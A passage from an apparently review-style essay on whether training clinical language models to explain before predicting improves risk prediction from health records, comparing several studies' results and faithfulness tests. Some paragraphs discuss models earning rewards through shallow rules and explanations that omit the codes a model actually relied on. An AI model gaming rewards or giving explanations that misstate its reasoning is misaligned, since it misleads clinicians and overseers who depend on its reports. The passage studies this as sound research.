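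GPT-5.4 received each training record and its correct answer, and wrote an explanation using only what was in the record. The researchers then fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to produce one of three outputs: the label alone, a free-form explanation followed by the label, or a three-step explanation followed by the label. With three training set sizes, four learning rates and seven ways of generating the answer, this gave 504 configurations.

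| Training target | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.504 | 0.849 |
| Free-form explanation, then label | 0.604 | 0.313 | 0.698 |
| Three-step explanation, then label | 0.592 | 0.306 | 0.693 |

The 504 configurations come from only 72 trained models, all tested on the same 853 people, so they are not independent results. Still, the gap is large, and even the best model that explained first did worse than a typical label-only model. Going from about 1,500 to 15,300 training examples raised the mean AUROC by 0.065 with labels only, by 0.030 with free-form explanations and by almost nothing with three-step ones, so more data did not narrow the gap. Qwen3-8B, which its developers designed for reasoning, did better than the other model with labels only but worse with explanations.

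Poor explanations don't seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly, with average scores between 7.0 and 8.7 for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and faithfulness to the record. Su and colleagues also put five worked examples with explanations in the prompt of models that had not been fine-tuned, and the mean AUROC rose from 0.552 to 0.648. They take this as a sign that the explanations contain useful information, but they did not test the same examples without explanations, so the examples alone might account for the rise.

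In one cardiovascular comparison, again with UK Biobank data, the label-only model also had the higher AUROC, 0.669 against 0.632. Each model was trained only once, so this result adds only a little evidence.

### Putting the answer first

In the most informative experiment, Su and colleagues changed only the order of the output, training models to give the label first and then the same free-form explanation.

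| Training target | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUPRC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B | AUPRC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.473 | 0.771 | 0.516 |
| Explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.390 | 0.676 | 0.404 |
| Label, then explanation | 0.814 | 0.567 | 0.788 | 0.505 |

When the label came before the explanation, the models predicted about as well as those trained on labels only, or slightly better. This rules out the possibility that the damage occurs because a single label contributes too little to the training loss next to a hundred or more words of explanation, since the label is just as small a part of the text in either order.

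Su and colleagues offer two reasons why explaining first does harm. One is that a medically sensible explanation mentions risk factors that are also common among people who stay healthy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people will develop dementia, and that hypertension affects 60% of them and 50% of the rest. Of the 520 people with hypertension, 120 will develop dementia, or 23%, which is barely above the overall 20%. If delirium affects 5% of those who will develop dementia and 0.5% of the rest, 10 of the 14 people with delirium will develop dementia, or 71%. Among the people who will develop dementia, an explanation can truthfully mention hypertension for 120 but delirium for only 10. A model that learns to write such explanations will therefore mention hypertension often without getting much practice at judging how much it matters.

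The other reason is that GPT-5.4 had the answer when it wrote the explanations. In training, the prediction model learns to predict a label from an explanation written to support that label. In use, it has to write its own explanation without the answer and base its prediction on that text, which may be wrong.

This suggests that the explanation itself is a shortcut. It nearly reveals the label in training, so the model can learn to predict the label from the explanation instead of from the record. Once it does, the label provides almost no further gradient for learning which codes matter. Su and colleagues did not test this account, but the results in *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) are consistent with it. Shin and Kim trained a language model to predict death, long stays and readmission, using about 2,500 MIMIC-IV explanations written with the outcome known. The model gave a probability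 below 2% or above 98% in 99.8% of its answers, but its average AUROC was only 0.658. A version that answered directly scored 0.873, although it also had many more training examples.

Su and colleagues' dementia study also has some evidence about reliance, from comparing the average predicted risk of people with and without each feature. In the best label-only model, the features with the largest differences included delirium, Parkinson's disease and cerebrovascular disease. The best model with free-form explanations kept some of these but added disorders of the cornea and retina, interstitial lung disease and duodenal ulcers, which are closer to signs of generally poor health. It raised 86 false alarms, many for people who smoked or had high body weight or high blood fats, while the label-only model raised 26. The explanation model also missed some future patients because their records contained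 no explicit dementia code.

If anything, training on explanations seems to have increased the reliance on loose associations. However, a difference in average risk doesn't show that a code caused the prediction, because people with retinal disorders also tend to have other diseases. Deleting the code and repeating the prediction would have been a stronger test.

### How far do the two studies conflict?

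The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both trained models to explain before answering, using explanations written by a model that knew the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that this worked better than no fine-tuning. Su and colleagues' dementia study found the same on average, with scores of about 0.60 for models that explained first and about 0.55 for models without fine-tuning. Su and colleagues also found that training on labels alone worked much better than training on explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not test labels alone.

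The difference between the tasks could also matter, because predicting a chronic disease at the next visit is easy to justify in a sentence if the patient already has it, whereas predicting a first diagnosis of dementia depends on many weak signals that differ between people. The graph and the removal of explanations with wrong conclusions might also have helped. Fine-tuning Llama on the same MIMIC-III visits, once with labels only and once with the label before the explanation, would show whether a real disagreement remains.

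The amount of training data may also matter. Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested reliance directly, using logical inference and common-sense questions on which misleading patterns give the wrong answer. Training models to explain their answers sometimes reduced the reliance when data were scarce, but tended to increase it when data were plentiful. Larger models benefited more. The result may not carry over to medical codes, because the tasks were not medical and the largest model had 774 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the models in the dementia study.

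### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of explanations written with the answer known, because the model writes its own and receives a reward when its final answer is right. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to Llama-3-3B and four new diagnoses from EHRSHOT. For each patient, the model writes a group of answers, and training strengthens those with a positive advantage:

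advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. If 3 of 12 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The explanation before a right answer gets the same credit whether or not it is sound.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning alone, ordinary fine-tuning on explanations from a GPT model, and the two in sequence. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on cases and its accuracy on non-cases. Guessing gives 50%.

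| Training | Heart attack | Hyperlipidaemia | Hypertension | Pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| Explanations only | 64.0 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 69.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.2 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 81.8 |
| Explanations, then reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 80.4 |

Training on explanations before reinforcement learning helped for hyperlipidaemia and hypertension but not for heart attacks. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because there were only a few hundred explanations for heart attacks, and because with just two possible answers, a model can earn rewards through "shallow decision rules" that need no clinical reasoning. They did not look for such rules, but the idea is plausible, since a rule such as "yes if the record contains existing heart disease" would earn many rewards. With reinforcement learning alone, the explanations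 also became much shorter, as one would expect if the model didn't need them.

A model trained with reinforcement learning only on hyperlipidaemia also predicted the other three diagnoses better than a model fine-tuned only on hyperlipidaemia explanations. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning carries over between diseases. However, all the patients came from Stanford, so the model could just as well have carried over patterns in Stanford's records.

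Shin and Kim found that adding reinforcement learning after training on explanations raised their model's average AUROC from 0.658 to 0.866. The version that answered directly scored 0.873. Reinforcement learning can apparently recover most of the performance lost by explaining first, but the explanations still brought no gain in average AUROC.

### Explanations that start from co-occurrence

*EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used co-occurrence to choose the content of 300,000 explanations produced from MIMIC-IV. For each outcome, such as a diagnosis, the researchers selected items from the patient's record that appeared with it more than five times as often as expected by chance. They then searched the UMLS, the American medical thesaurus, for chains of relations linking these items to the outcome, and used GPT-4o to turn the chains into an explanation.

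The search can remove pairs of codes with no known medical connection, but it can't show whether a known connection is the reason two codes appear together. For example, a coding rule requires the codes for cirrhosis and enlarged veins in the gullet to be recorded together, and this pair would probably pass both steps. The explanation would then describe the medical link, but a model trained on it could still rely on the coding rule.

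Before this stage, Liao and colleagues trained the model on about 3.5 million cases without explanations, including a form of next-event pretraining that they say helped it learn co-occurrence. They then compared versions of the model on 24 tasks, such as predicting diagnoses or treatments. The smallest version had an average F1 score of 0.506 without training on explanations. With that training, it scored 0.530 when it answered directly and 0.544 when it wrote an explanation first. The 72-billion-parameter version improved by similar amounts.

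This seems to contradict the dementia study, but the versions trained on explanations had also gone through reinforcement learning, which may account for some or all of the gain. The explanations also covered only tasks in which the model names diagnoses, tests or treatments, not yes-or-no predictions of risk. Without training on Stanford data, the largest model had the best AUROC on EHRSHOT among language models of similar size. That is evidence of accuracy at another hospital, but the other models had no comparable training on health records, so the comparison doesn't show what the explanations contributed.

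*Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewards a language model partly for citing the features that a smaller model, trained only on patient records, pays most attention to. The larger model could therefore learn the smaller model's shortcuts and give medical justifications for them. The paper did not test whether this happens, and its data were laboratory results rather than diagnosis codes.

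### Does a fluent explanation show what the model used?

An explanation can be medically correct and match the patient's record without describing how the model reached its prediction. If the model gives its prediction first, the explanation can't have influenced it. If the model writes the explanation first, the explanation can influence the prediction, but the model may still use diagnosis codes that the explanation doesn't mention.

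Clinicians' ratings of explanations don't show whether training on them reduces the reliance, because clinicians judge the text. Medical experts gave the *EHR-R1* explanations an average of more than 4 out of 5 for how well they supported the outcome, but a model trained on them may still use different evidence. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), an endocrinologist who reviewed a few cases found some explanations close to expert judgement and others that sounded plausible but overemphasised weak or irrelevant signals.

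A correct answer doesn't show that a model's explanation reflects how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often depended less on the concepts the models cited than incorrect answers did, possibly because easy questions contain several clues, so removing the cited one makes no difference.

Shin and Kim checked whether the findings their model cited appeared in patients' records. After training on explanations, 58% of the findings matched nothing in the record. A reward for citing real findings reduced this to 44%, with almost no effect on AUROC. The true figures may be lower, because the automatic check compared words and could miss a paraphrase such as "kidney failure" for "renal failure".

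They then hid the events that the model had cited and had it write a new explanation and answer. As a control, they hid the same number of uncited events. Over 2,062 cases, the predicted probability changed by an average of 1.3 percentage points whichever set was hidden, so the cited events apparently mattered no more to the answer than the uncited ones. However, the model also had a compressed summary of the whole record, which still contained traces of the hidden events, so the test may underestimate their influence.

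*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Both views could be right, since an explanation may help someone predict a model's next answer but still omit a diagnosis code that the model relies on.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) uses two tests that could detect such an omission. The first deletes the evidence a model cites, which should change the prediction more than deleting random passages does. The second keeps only the cited evidence, which should change the prediction less than keeping only random passages does. When the study applied the tests to predictions about clinical trials, deleting the cited passages moved the language models' predictions in the expected direction for 68% to 74% of trials.

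The two-hospital example shows why both tests are necessary. A patient has both S, the code from the software bundle, and C, the clinically central finding. The model from the first hospital gives her a risk of 94%, and its explanation mentions only C, as a doctor's would. Deleting C lowers the risk to 43%, so the explanation passes the first test. But it fails the second, because keeping C and deleting S lowers the risk even further, to 16%, which shows that the model relied more on the code the explanation omits.

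These tests check whether an explanation accurately describes how the model made its prediction, not whether training on explanations reduced the reliance. To test that, researchers could train one model on labels only, one to explain before answering and one to answer before explaining, all on the same patients, and then remove S from the same test records. If training on explanations reduces the reliance, removing S should change the predictions of the two models trained on them less than those of the label-only model, while removing C should change them at least as much.
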